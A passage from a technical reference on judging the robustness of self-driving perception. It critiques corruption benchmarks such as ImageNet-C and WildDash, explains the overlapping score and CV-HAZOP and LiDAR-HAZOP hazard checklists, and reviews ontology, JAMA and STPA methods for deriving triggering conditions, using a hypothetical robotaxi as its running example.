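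For one motion corruption in the results table, each of four consecutive detectors has the same entry for KITTI-C as for nuScenes-C, although the datasets and metrics differ. One set is probably a copying error. The KITTI-C scores also cover only cars, so they are of little use for assessing a pedestrian detector.

MultiCorrupt compares five detectors by the share of their clean score that they keep under corruption. SparseFusion had the highest clean mAP (71.0), but CMT, at 70.3, was the most robust. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this partly to CMT's design, which keeps camera and lidar information separate until late, and partly to its training, which randomly left out whole sensors. The benchmark includes missing cameras, so CMT's training resembled part of the test.

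### The overlapping score

A model that is robust to one kind of noise is probably robust to another, so a list with many kinds of noise is less varied than it looks. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) criticises the usual lists as arbitrary selections and offers a score for how far two corruptions test the same ability.

They train three identical networks. Network m1 sees c1 on half of its training images, m2 sees c2 on half, and the standard network sees only clean images. All three then classify a clean test set, the same set with c1 and the same set with c2. Robustness, R, is again the share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps. The overlapping score is

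O = max{0, ½ × (g₁ + g₂)}

g₁ = [R(m1 on c2) − R(standard on c2)] ÷ [R(m2 on c2) − R(standard on c2)]

g₂ = [R(m2 on c1) − R(standard on c1)] ÷ [R(m1 on c1) − R(standard on c1)]

The numerator of g₁ is what a network gains on c2 by training on c1, and the denominator is what it gains by training on c2 itself. So g₁ is the share of the full benefit that carries over, and g₂ is the same in the other direction. The score is 1 if c1 and c2 are the same corruption and 0 if training on one doesn't help with the other.

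Suppose, with invented numbers, that c1 is defocus blur and c2 is motion blur. On motion blur, the standard network has a robustness of 0.50, the network trained on defocus blur 0.70 and the network trained on motion blur 0.90, so g₁ = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5. On defocus blur, the standard network has a robustness of 0.40, the network trained on motion blur 0.64 and the network trained on defocus blur 0.80, so g₂ = 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. The two blurs therefore overlap by 0.55.

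Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of ImageNet-C's corruptions. The computation used thirty trained networks of two designs and took two weeks on one graphics processor. The noises overlap strongly with one another. More surprisingly, so do all the corruptions that damage fine texture: the noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression. Blur therefore affects the ImageNet-C average through its own four entries and through the other corruptions that overlap with it, while brightness has one entry and overlaps with few others. Laugros and colleagues call such a benchmark unbalanced.

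They then checked whether the imbalance appears in real models. They split the list into the eight corruptions that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. They looked at a standard network and four that other researchers had trained to be more robust. The table gives corruption errors, so lower is better. "Border" and "obstruction" are two corruptions that aren't part of ImageNet-C.

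| Training method | Eight overlapping types | Other seven types | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods gain about two to four times as much on the overlapping corruptions as on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this directly to the imbalance, because researchers judge their methods on ImageNet-C and so favour whatever helps against blur and noise. Their explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it. The standard network makes more errors on the overlapping types, which leaves more room to improve, and texture damage may be easier to train against.

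### How a redundant list shifts an average

Take two invented pedestrian detectors, C and D, and a benchmark with four corruptions:

| | Noise | Fog | Glare | Darkness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| Detector D | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.575 |

D is ahead on the list of four corruptions. If the benchmark's designers replace "noise" with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, and each detector scores the same on all three as it did on "noise", C's mean rises to 3.6 ÷ 6 = 0.60 and D's falls to 3.3 ÷ 6 = 0.55, which puts C ahead. The list of six looks more thorough, but the ranking changed only because noise now counts for half the average instead of a quarter.

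Averaging within each family first, and then across families, restores the original order. This method doesn't always change the average much. Nine of the 27 corruptions behind nuScenes-C are noise and only four are weather, yet RoboDistill's average is 65.5 if every corruption counts equally and 64.7 if each of the five groups does. Neither average shows its score of 47.3 for a reduced field of view, which a safety assessor would want to see first.

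Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption only if it overlaps with nothing already on the list. This makes sense for ranking classifiers but could do harm in a safety argument, because rain and fog may well overlap and a robotaxi has to be safe in both. An evenly balanced list also doesn't reflect how often each condition occurs in the operational design domain (ODD).

### Tuning to a fixed list

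When many groups report scores on the same list for years, their models start to fit it. Hendrycks and Dietterich warned that fitting the listed corruptions directly would make researchers overestimate robustness, and they supplied the four spare corruptions so that researchers would not need to fit the listed ones.

RoboDistill was fitted directly to the benchmark's corruptions. Its image encoder starts from SAM, a large general-purpose vision model. The developers train it further by corrupting driving images, hiding parts of them and having the network reconstruct the clean originals, using all the benchmark's corruption types at all five severities. The KITTI-C score in rain is 56.8 with the original SAM and 86.8 with the adapted version. It is unknown how much of this 30-point gain comes from training on the test corruptions, because the extra training also used driving images, which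 the original SAM had not been adapted to, and *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* includes no comparison with a version trained on clean driving images alone. The paper nevertheless describes the 27 corruptions as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training.

Models can also become fitted to a list without training on it, because researchers keep the methods that score well on it and drop the others. Laugros and colleagues modelled further corruptions and found two that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C (the last two columns of the table above). "Border" paints over the edges of the image, and "obstruction" covers a square patch, much as mud on the lens would. DeepAugment has the lowest errors on ImageNet-C and the highest on both of these. Three of the four robust networks do worse than the standard one on both. A team that chose its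 detector by the benchmark average could therefore end up with the one that handles a dirty lens worst. However, these networks are image classifiers, and nobody has shown the same for the kind of detector the robotaxi uses.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite work in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other types, and Michaelis and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on a variety of distortions still generalise poorly to new ones.

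There is newer evidence on the other side. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, add a module to existing detectors that predicts the current scene from the previous moment and the car's own motion, and then uses the prediction to repair the corrupted data. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes computed to cause errors), and tested it on five corruptions that they had held back. The scores here are nuScenes detection scores, which combine mAP with errors in position, size and speed, for BEVFormer:

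| | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 51.8 | 53.3 |
| Five corruptions used in training | 33.8 | 51.1 |
| Five held-back corruptions | 27.9 | 50.8 |

The module works almost as well on the held-back corruptions. This fits its design, since a prediction from the previous moment doesn't depend much on what the current corruption looks like. But the held-back corruptions closely resemble the ones used in training. Darkness multiplies the pixel values by a factor below one, while the brightness corruption used in training multiplies them by a factor above one. A camera crash blanks some of the six views, while the lost frames used in training replace some of them. The third adversarial attack, like the two used in training, computes small pixel changes. The experiment shows that a gain can carry over to related corruptions, but not whether it would carry over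 to something as different as mud. The robotaxi's developers could test this by withholding a whole family of corruptions, such as everything that blocks part of the lens, from the people who train the detector.

### The case for a fixed list

Most of these authors never claimed that their lists covered an ODD. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a standard benchmark that would stop researchers from changing the criteria or picking the corruptions on which their own model does best. A list with gaps can serve that purpose if it is public and the same for everyone. For example, DenseNet-121, an image classifier, makes more errors on clean photographs than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but has a lower mCE (73.4% against 76.7%). Anyone with the same images can repeat that comparison, and discovering another corruption would not change the result for the original 15.

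Synthetic corruption also holds the scene constant. In DRIVE-C, every degraded clip matches its clean original pixel for pixel, so a difference in a model's output must come from the degradation. Recordings from a real foggy morning and a real clear one also differ in traffic, light and much else. A fixed list works well for a developer who wants to know whether a new fusion rule helps in fog or whether a software update broke something. Changing the list every year to make it more complete would leave old and new scores incomparable.

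Benchmark scores are comparable only if the systems were trained in the same way. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to state clearly whether they trained on the benchmark's corruptions. RoboDistill's developers state that they did, so its score of 69.0 in snow comes from a system trained on the benchmark's snow corruption. The same table lists a score of 5.7 for BEVFormer, a detector from 2022. The gap between the two scores combines four years of improvement in detectors with an unknown contribution from training on the corruptions.

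## Deriving conditions with guide words

Most published corruption lists rest on their authors' judgement, so an assessor can't trace why a list includes one condition and not another. Chemical engineers have a more traceable method for finding dangers in a plant, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They divide the plant into parts, list the quantities that describe each part, and combine every quantity with a fixed set of prompts called guide words, such as "more", "less" and "no". When they combine "more" with the pressure in a pipe, they ask what could raise the pressure and what would happen next.

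Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* to create a checklist of visual hazards, their name for conditions that degrade image data. In ISO 21448 terms, a visual hazard is a potential triggering condition. They preferred HAZOP to failure mode analysis and fault trees because it works when little is known about the system and because its guide words give people ideas.

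### From the light source to the algorithm

A HAZOP starts with a model of the system, which in this case follows the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off one or more objects and reaches the camera. The camera turns it into digital data, which an algorithm uses to infer what is in the scene. Information can be lost at every step. The analysts record each hazard at the step where the loss first occurs, even if the effect appears only in the algorithm's output.

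The model has seven parts, which Zendel and colleagues call locations:

1. light sources
2. the medium
3. a single object
4. several objects and their effects on one another
5. the camera's optics and mechanics
6. the camera's electronics
7. the algorithm

Parameters describe each location. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters in total.

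Seven of the 17 guide words are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Zendel and colleagues added five for space, such as "where else" and "close/remote", and five for time, such as "early/late" and "faster/slower".

Combining 52 parameters with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. Several experts, including at least three of the authors for every location, worked through the same combinations and then compared and discussed their results. For each combination, they recorded its possible meanings, their consequences and the hazards that could result. They dismissed a combination as meaningless only if none of them could interpret it. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

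### One row in full

The entry that applies the guide word "more" to the intensity of light sources means that a light source shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is that lit objects are overexposed. Zendel and colleagues separate consequences from hazards because a consequence can be harmless or even useful. For example, more light usually helps a camera at night.

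The entry is generic, so the robotaxi's developers have to rewrite it for their own task. They would ask which light sources in the city can be brighter than the camera can handle. Low sun is one, and oncoming headlights, which the robotaxi's table omits, are another. They might rewrite the hazard as "Headlights behind a crossing pedestrian wash out her outline, and she is missing from the camera's detections," which is specific enough to turn into a test.

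Other published entries show how far the prompts reach:

| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is closer than expected | The software takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand in a regular pattern | The software confuses them with one another |
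| Optics, aperture | Where else | Reflections between lenses project the outline of the aperture | The software takes the projection for an object |
| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | Details are lost to underexposure |

The method could also have led the developers to steam, which their list omits. Applying "more" to particles in the medium suggests fog, dust, spray and steam. Applying "spatial aperiodic", the guide word for irregular patterns, to transparency suggests air that is clear in one place and opaque in another. For example, a plume from a street vent can hide one pedestrian while the rest of the street looks normal. A participant still has to know about the vents, but the guide words give that person a reason to mention them.

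### Measuring datasets against the checklist

To try out the checklist, six experts adapted it to stereo vision, which estimates depth by matching points between the images of two cameras. They judged 552 of the 947 entries not applicable and 289 relevant. They couldn't decide on the other 106 from the existing test data alone. Then they looked for at least one example of each relevant hazard in two indoor Middlebury datasets and in KITTI, which was recorded on roads.

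| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The three datasets together contain at most 167 of the 289 relevant hazards, a total that assumes no hazard appears in more than one dataset. At least 122 are therefore in none of them. Zendel and colleagues found that many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together were missing from all three. The 106 undecided entries make the shares uncertain. If all of them were relevant, KITTI's coverage could be anywhere from 19% (if it contained none of them) to 46% (if it contained all of them).

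The experts outlined the hazards they found, and Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if the match was off by more than two pixels. For every algorithm on every dataset, the error rate was higher inside the outlines than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23 (1.6 on average). Boxes of the same size in random places had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the outlined areas doesn't explain the difference.

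This is good evidence that the hazards on the list are difficult for software, but not that the list is complete, because nobody could outline a hazard that wasn't on it.

### Why a count of hazards ignores exposure

A dataset that covers 26% of the relevant hazards may represent much more or less than 26% of difficult driving, because some hazards are more frequent than others. Suppose that ten visual hazards are relevant to the robotaxi, and that no two occur at once. Dirty sensor covers are present in 8% of its driving, low sun in 6%, and each of the other eight hazards in 0.1%. A dataset with only the eight rare hazards covers 80% of the list but about 5% of the driving in which a hazard is present, while one with only dirt and low sun covers 20% of the list and about 95% of that driving.

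The count also depends on how finely the experts divided their entries, just as a benchmark's average depends on how many kinds of noise it lists. One example, however mild, was enough for a hazard to count as found. A developer can use the checklist to find gaps, but needs separate data on how often each condition occurs before deciding which gap to close first.

### The same analysis for lidar

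The reference depths in the KITTI experiment came from a laser scanner and were available for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those inside the outlines. Reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the cameras. A manufacturer that adds a lidar to compensate for a weak camera therefore has to identify which conditions degrade both.

Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, addressed this with a LiDAR-HAZOP. They kept most of the camera model but added a location for the laser emitter, and parameters for registration, the step that combines single distance measurements into one point cloud. Five experts then produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an entry in the stereo-vision list:

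| Location, parameter and guide word | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Light sources, intensity, more | A directly lit object is overexposed | A bright source saturates the sensor and the signal is lost |
| Object, reflectance, no | A very dark object shows neither texture nor shading | The object returns no signal and becomes invisible |
| Object, transparency, more | A highly transparent object is invisible | The lidar measures the scenery behind the object |
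| Object, reflectance, where else | Not applicable | A retroreflector surrounds the object with false copies |

The second row describes the pedestrian in the dark coat. At night, she could be hard to detect for the same reason with both of the robotaxi's sensors.

The experts started from the camera entries, so they were more likely to find hazards that lidars and cameras share than hazards that affect only a lidar. The number 136 therefore does not measure how many of a lidar's weaknesses a camera shares. The last row shows that some links lead to an entry with no meaning for a camera.

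Zendel and colleagues also reproduced some hazards in a dark laboratory, with an inexpensive 2019 lidar about 2.5 m from the test objects. When they scanned a glass jug, most of the measured points lay on the wall behind it, as they had predicted in their list. To test "more intensity", they used infrared lamps with over four times the lidar's power at its wavelength. The lamps had no noticeable effect when they lit the object, but caused gaps in the point cloud around them when they faced the lidar. For this lidar, low sun shining into the sensor is therefore a more plausible problem than strong light on the pedestrian.

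The very dark surfaces returned as many points as the reference surface, displaced on average by about 2 cm at most, which would make no difference to braking. But echoes weaken with distance, and a car has to notice a pedestrian from much farther away than the 2.5 m in this test. In road data, Zendel and colleagues did find black signs that left gaps in the point cloud.

### Why two sensors do not fail independently

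The road data came from A2D2, Audi's public dataset of camera images and lidar point clouds. Zendel and colleagues ran image classifiers on about 41,000 frames to find those in which a visual hazard degraded the camera image. People then inspected the point cloud for each of the 3,455 flagged frames and rated its degradation as none, low or high.

| Hazard in the camera image | Flagged frames | False alarms | None | Low | High | High, as a share of correct flags |
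|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 | 0.1% |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 | 29% |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 | 15% |

Overexposure rarely coincided with lidar problems because it mostly affected bright sky, which returns no laser echo anyway. Many of the frames with particles showed spray from cars on wet motorways. In those frames, the point clouds lacked parts of the road and of other vehicles.

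A common calculation assumes that camera and lidar misses are independent. If each sensor misses one pedestrian in a hundred, both then miss the same pedestrian only once in 10,000 encounters. A shared cause such as spray makes this assumption false.

Suppose spray is present in 2% of the robotaxi's encounters with pedestrians. Each sensor misses 30% of pedestrians in spray and 0.1% otherwise, or about 0.7% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that both sensors miss about one pedestrian in 20,500. But in spray alone, both miss 30% × 30% = 9%, and 2% of 9% is 0.18% of all encounters, or about one in 555. That is 37 times the rate given by multiplying the overall rates.

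This example even assumes that the misses are independent within spray, so the developers could calculate the joint miss rate for each condition separately and then average the results. The average would still be too optimistic if spray varies in density, because the thickest spray would tend to blind both sensors at once.

The A2D2 check doesn't provide the rates for such a calculation. Zendel and colleagues inspected only frames that the classifiers had flagged, so they did not measure how often the lidar was degraded when the camera image was good. The overexposed frames offer a rough comparison, and severe lidar degradation was very rare in them. The ratings also describe the quality of the point clouds, not missed pedestrians, and motorway spray is probably worse than spray at 50 km/h. Still, the results are enough to reject a safety argument that assumes independence. A second sensor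 can help a great deal, but developers have to show how much it helps in each condition that affects both sensors.

### How WildDash turned the checklist into a benchmark

In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the checklist to choose test images for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or person. They dropped most hazards that involve time, because the software sees only one image at a time, and rewrote the remaining relevant entries for driving. They then searched dashcam videos from around the world for scenes with those hazards, selected about 1,800 candidate frames and reduced these to a public set of 70 and a hidden benchmark set of 156.

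Ideally each hazard would have had its own score, but there were too few images for that, and some effects have no identifiable cause. A blurred image may come from motion or from a badly focused lens. Zendel and colleagues therefore grouped the entries into ten risk clusters:

- blur, including compression artefacts
- coverage of the road, for example by leaves or snow
- lens distortion
- the vehicle's own hood in the image
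- occlusion
- overexposure
- particles, such as fog, rain and snow
- underexposure
- variations, meaning unusual examples of a class
- the windscreen, including smudges, raindrops and reflections

Every frame has a severity label of "none", "low" or "high" for each cluster. A "high" label means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes how people or vehicles look.

The hidden set also includes 15 negative test cases, images that the software should report it cannot process, such as an aquarium, a close-up of a white wall and a street scene with inverted colours. The software earns credit for marking these images as invalid. In some cases, such as an upside-down street, it also earns credit for a correct class. Ordinary scores reward guessing because they give no credit for reporting failure, but a robotaxi needs to detect when something like a plastic bag is covering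 its camera.

### The impact formula

The WildDash benchmark site calculates the impact of each hazard from the scores on its three groups of frames, here called M:

impact = min(M_low, M_high) ÷ max(M_none, M_low) − 1

Suppose a network scores 0.60 on frames without blur, 0.54 on frames with a little blur ("low") and 0.42 on frames with a lot. The impact of blur is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 − 1 = −30%. The "low" frames appear in both halves of the formula because they are borderline cases. The site changes any positive result to zero.

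Taking a minimum and a maximum biases the formula towards negative impacts. In the 2018 results, one network scored 31.0 on the frames without a certain hazard, 28.6 on the "low" frames and 32.8 on the "high" ones. The formula gives an impact of −8%, although the network did best where the hazard was strongest. Such reversals can occur because the three groups contain different streets, unlike the severity levels of a synthetic corruption, which are applied to the same images.

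For WildDash 2, the larger second version, Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022) collected 5,032 frames and tested whether each difference was larger than chance would explain, as they report in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*. For a network trained on an earlier dataset, particles had an impact of −30%, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Windscreen effects had an impact of −29%. After further training that included WildDash 2 images, the impact of particles halved to −15%, but that of the windscreen shrank only to −26%. This should interest the robotaxi's developers, because sensor contamination is one of their six factors.

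Lens distortion had a measured impact of zero, but only about five frames (0.1%) had strong distortion, too few to show that it is harmless.

### What clustering loses

The robotaxi doesn't drive in snow, but the score for the "particles" cluster mixes snow with fog and rain. Suppose a detector loses 50% of its performance in heavy fog and 10% in heavy snow, and the cluster contains equal amounts of each. The cluster's overall loss would be about 30%, which understates the loss in fog, the only one of the two conditions the robotaxi will meet. In 2018, Zendel and colleagues noticed large variations within the cluster and planned to divide it, but WildDash 2 still had a single cluster for particles.

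Cluster scores also don't show what needs fixing. Motion blur calls for a shorter exposure, defocus for a better lens and compression artefacts for a higher data rate, yet all three lower the same blur score. A benchmark can also have images in all ten clusters while omitting most of the checklist entries grouped into them. Developers who want to use the checklist in a completeness argument should therefore record which original entries each image represents, even if they report scores only by cluster.

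### Mapping DRIVE-C onto the seven locations

The CV-HAZOP model can also expose gaps in a list made without it. Aher groups the 12 degradations in DRIVE-C into weather, optical and sensor families. The table assigns them to the CV-HAZOP locations instead and adds the robotaxi's six factors. The mapping is this reference's own, and some assignments are debatable. For instance, motion blur depends on both the camera's movement and its exposure time, so it could go under "optics and mechanics" or "electronics".

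| Location | DRIVE-C | Robotaxi | Example missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Glare, low light | Sun glare, ambient light | Flickering lamps |
| Medium | Fog, rain, snow | Fog, rain | A plume of steam |
| Single object | None | Lidar data loss | A grey coat against a grey wall |
| Several objects | None | None | A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window |
| Optics and mechanics | Motion blur, defocus blur, lens occlusion | Sensor contamination | Reflections between lenses |
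| Electronics | Sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure, JPEG compression | None | Parts of the image recorded at different moments |
| Algorithm | None | None | Rounding errors |

DRIVE-C has nothing in three of the seven locations. Two of those gaps exist because a corruption changes the data but not the scene. A grey coat or a reflection in a window is part of the scene, so the developers would have to record or render new scenes to test it. A benchmark made entirely of image corruptions will therefore tend to lack the hazards that come from objects, however many corruptions it includes.

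A location with several entries can still have gaps. Aher describes DRIVE-C's fog as homogeneous, meaning equally dense everywhere, so it can't represent steam that hides one part of the street. The guide word "spatial aperiodic" separates these two cases, which a heading such as "fog" would group together.

### Is the list exhaustive?

Zendel and colleagues aim for CV-HAZOP to be an exhaustive checklist, but they write that the list is not final and that they will update it with experience from testing and operation. By 2023 the public version had 1,470 entries (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*), 523 more than in 2015. Some of the additions may be specialised versions of existing entries, which users can also add, rather than newly discovered hazards. Zendel concludes that no definitive test dataset exists, since test data can never fully match the open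 world.

A HAZOP can only find deviations from a model, so anything missing from the model will probably be missing from the list. For example, the camera model had no registration parameters, so engineers who used it unchanged for a lidar would have had no prompt to ask what happens when the measurements from one sweep don't fit together.

The choice of guide words matters just as much. With only the seven standard ones, the 52 parameters would have given 364 combinations instead of 884. More than half of the combinations therefore come from the words for space and time that Zendel and colleagues added. Another team might have added words for something else, although each new word means 52 more combinations to discuss.

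The experts then have to think of an answer to each prompt, and they can wrongly dismiss one. In the stereo-vision trial, they discarded 552 entries as not applicable. If they were wrong about 2% of these, they missed about 11 relevant hazards. The robotaxi's developers could ask a second group to review a random sample of the discarded entries without seeing the first group's decisions.

The Manufacturing Technology Committee's training guide *Hazard & Operability Analysis (HAZOP)* (2014) explains that HAZOP assumes risk events arise from deviations from design or operating intentions. This suits a chemical plant, where engineers have specified the right pressure for every pipe. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody has specified for it what a normal pedestrian looks like. It may miss a person in a wheelchair in perfect light and clear air because its training data included few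 wheelchairs. The "variations" cluster in WildDash shows that experts can still think of such cases, but the guide words help less when no physical quantity has departed from its normal range.

Most of the evidence for the method in computer vision also comes from one group at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, which wrote the checklist, built WildDash and carried out the lidar study. An independent team could repeat the analysis from the same model to show how much the result depends on who does it.

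Despite these weaknesses, a HAZOP has an advantage over a list based on judgement because it records every combination the experts considered, including the ones they rejected. If steam is missing, the assessor can look up "medium, transparency, spatial aperiodic" and see whether the experts rejected that combination or never interpreted it as steam. The developers can then correct that entry and check whether the same mistake affected others.

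The method is weaker at finding causes that act together, because the experts mostly consider one deviation at a time. For the low-sun accident, separate rows could list the glare and the dark coat without anyone connecting them to the fusion rule that made them dangerous together. Analysts find such connections with other methods, such as ontologies, which record how things in a scene relate, and system-theoretic analysis, which examines how the parts of a system interact.

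## Tracing causes through the sensing chain

CV-HAZOP starts from a general model of a camera, so every team that uses it works through the same prompts. Several groups have developed methods that instead start from one vehicle's sensors and software and trace how a condition on the road leads to a dangerous decision.

### Sources, stages and effects

*An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) divides perception into two stages. In the sensing stage, hardware produces raw data such as an image or a point cloud. In the recognition stage, software extracts features from the data and identifies objects. An error in an early step carries through to later ones.

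Some errors occur because physical conditions degrade the sensor data. In dense fog, for example, scattered light reduces the image's contrast until a pedestrian's outline disappears and the software misses her. Other errors occur even with good data, because the object resembles its background or something hides part of it. Xing and colleagues cite a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky. They describe every triggering condition in three parts. In this crash, the source is the white trailer against the sky, the affected stage is feature extraction, and the effect is a missed detection.

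To generate such conditions systematically, they wrote two ontologies. One lists the sources and their properties, in three classes:

- interactive entities, which the vehicle must recognise, such as pedestrians, obstacles and roadside structures
- disturbing entities, which the vehicle should ignore, such as leaves and litter
- environmental modifications, which change the whole scene, such as rain and darkness

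The other ontology covers the stages of the sensing chain. For a lidar, the sensing stages are transmission, propagation, reflection and reception of the signal, while a camera only receives light. The software for either sensor then extracts features, segments the scene, and classifies and tracks objects.

Rules determine which sources can affect which stages. Every source can affect sensing, but only interactive entities affect recognition directly. Rain in the air disturbs a lidar pulse as it travels, while droplets on the sensor's cover disturb it as it leaves and returns. Other rules describe how sources relate to one another. One source can hide another, cover or light its surface, be carried by it, or look like it. For example, rain can cover a road with water, which reflects the sun into the camera. These rules help analysts find causes that act together.

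The analysts then fill in a matrix of source properties against stage properties. They assume the worst case for each source property and mark how strongly it would affect the stage. For an obstacle made of a material that hardly reflects, the lidar matrix has three minus signs under echo intensity and one under the number of echoes. The analysts use these marks to write out the triggering conditions, adding a large distance where it would make detection harder. Finally, they give each condition two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how probable its worst case is and one for how critical the resulting insufficiency would be.

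### A trial on a road sweeper

Xing and colleagues tried the method on their own road sweeper, a Level 3 vehicle that drives itself but needs a person ready to take over. It has one camera for detecting pedestrians and cyclists and two lidars for detecting kerbs and other obstacles. Its software does not combine their data. The team identified 87 triggering conditions from seven sources, chose 20 that they considered typical, and staged them with real objects on a campus road.

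| Outcome | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | 2 | Water droplets on the lidar's cover |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 | Low sun behind a pedestrian, leaves on the camera, a pedestrian on a skateboard |
| Hesitant braking | 5 | Droplets on the camera, an umbrella hiding a pedestrian's head |
| Unintended behaviour without danger | 2 | A billboard with a picture of a person |
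| No unexpected behaviour | 5 | |

The first two rows contain the eight conditions that Xing and colleagues count as causing risky behaviour. Their account of the near collisions is inconsistent. They call them collisions in the text, but their results table records that the safety driver intervened. They also describe the second as involving a thin rod sticking out into the road, but give it the number of a different test, in which a cloth covered the kerb.

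In the six cases of wrong classification, the camera failed to recognise the pedestrian and the lidar detected a static obstacle. The sweeper therefore tried to steer around the person instead of stopping, which is dangerous if the person moves. With leaves over its camera, it kept driving because it had no effective way to check whether its sensors were working. A camera benchmark would have recorded a missed pedestrian in each case, but it wouldn't have predicted the swerve. The robotaxi combines its sensors' data, so the same conditions could affect it quite differently.

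Fifteen of the 20 conditions had an effect, but the team picked the 20 by hand, so the share among all 87 may differ. The other five might still be dangerous at another distance or a higher speed.

### Starting from the physics of the sensor

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) criticises two common ways of finding dangerous conditions, driving long distances and sorting recorded traffic into scenarios. The results of both depend on how much developers drive or record, so a factor they never encountered could still cause danger after release. Recordings that contain only images and vehicle paths may also lack the factors that make a vehicle misread its surroundings.

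The association (JAMA) instead derives conditions from physical principles. It separates traffic disturbances, perception disturbances and disturbances of the vehicle's motion. For perception, it describes "principle models" of how each type of sensor's measurement can go wrong:

| Sensor | Principle models |
|---|---|
| Radar | Large differences in signal strength, unwanted echoes from the road or surrounding structures, changes of angle, a signal too weak to stand out from noise |
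| Lidar | A weakened echo from the target, noise, echoes from something else such as raindrops |
| Camera | Part of the image hidden, detail or contrast lost because of something in between, overexposure |

The lidar row is easier to defend as complete than a list of weather types. If a working lidar fails to register an object in its field of view, the object's echo was too weak, noise masked it, or the lidar registered another echo in its place. The list of physical causes remains open. Steam, for example, weakens the pedestrian's echo and adds false ones. A benchmark that varies these two effects widely enough and includes small, dense clouds could therefore test for steam even if nobody had thought of it.

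ISO 34502 also has a category for perception disturbances. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis written at Volkswagen, summarises the standard's procedure. Developers identify the relevant scenarios from the ODD, then find the critical ones using risk factors, which make harm more probable or more severe. JAMA wrote its framework partly to build a common technical understanding for such international standards. A developer can follow the ISO procedure and use the Japanese sensor models to find the risk factors for perception.

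Researchers have also published cause-and-effect chains for sensor models. Zhu describes an extensive catalogue by Linnhoff and colleagues that follows a signal from emission through propagation and reception to object detection. The causes it lists are general, such as the pose of parts of an object, so the robotaxi's developers would still have to work out which situations in their city produce them.

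### Working backwards from the accident

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts at the other end of the chain. Nancy Leveson developed it on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when no component has failed. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied it to a driverless vehicle with a remote operator. They worked in five steps:

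1. They named a loss and a hazard that could cause it. The loss was death or injury, and the hazard was that the vehicle comes too close to a pedestrian.
2. They drew the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, actuators and sensors with the commands and feedback between them.
3. They looked for unsafe control actions. To do this, they combined each command with prompts such as "not given", "too late" and "too short". This gave 14 unsafe actions, of which they set aside two that involved errors by the remote operator.
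4. They wrote loss scenarios that explain how each of the remaining 12 actions could come about. There were 103.
5. They kept the 55 scenarios that could involve a functional insufficiency and looked for triggering conditions in the vehicle's surroundings.

In one loss scenario, the vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian because it misjudges its own motion. A pedestrian-detection benchmark could not expose this problem, since the detector might work perfectly. In another scenario, the vehicle brakes late because information from the perception system arrives late. This delay occurs because the sensors are not robust enough against glare from low sun.

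Graubohm and colleagues limited themselves to 18 triggering conditions, enough to cover the main types, so 18 isn't a measure of how many conditions STPA can find. For example, they distinguished only rain, wet roads, dirty roads and dirty vehicles, where ISO 21448 has a finer list. Some of the conditions were linked to more than 40 of the 55 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. Developers can use these links to look up which scenarios to examine again after changing, say, the camera.

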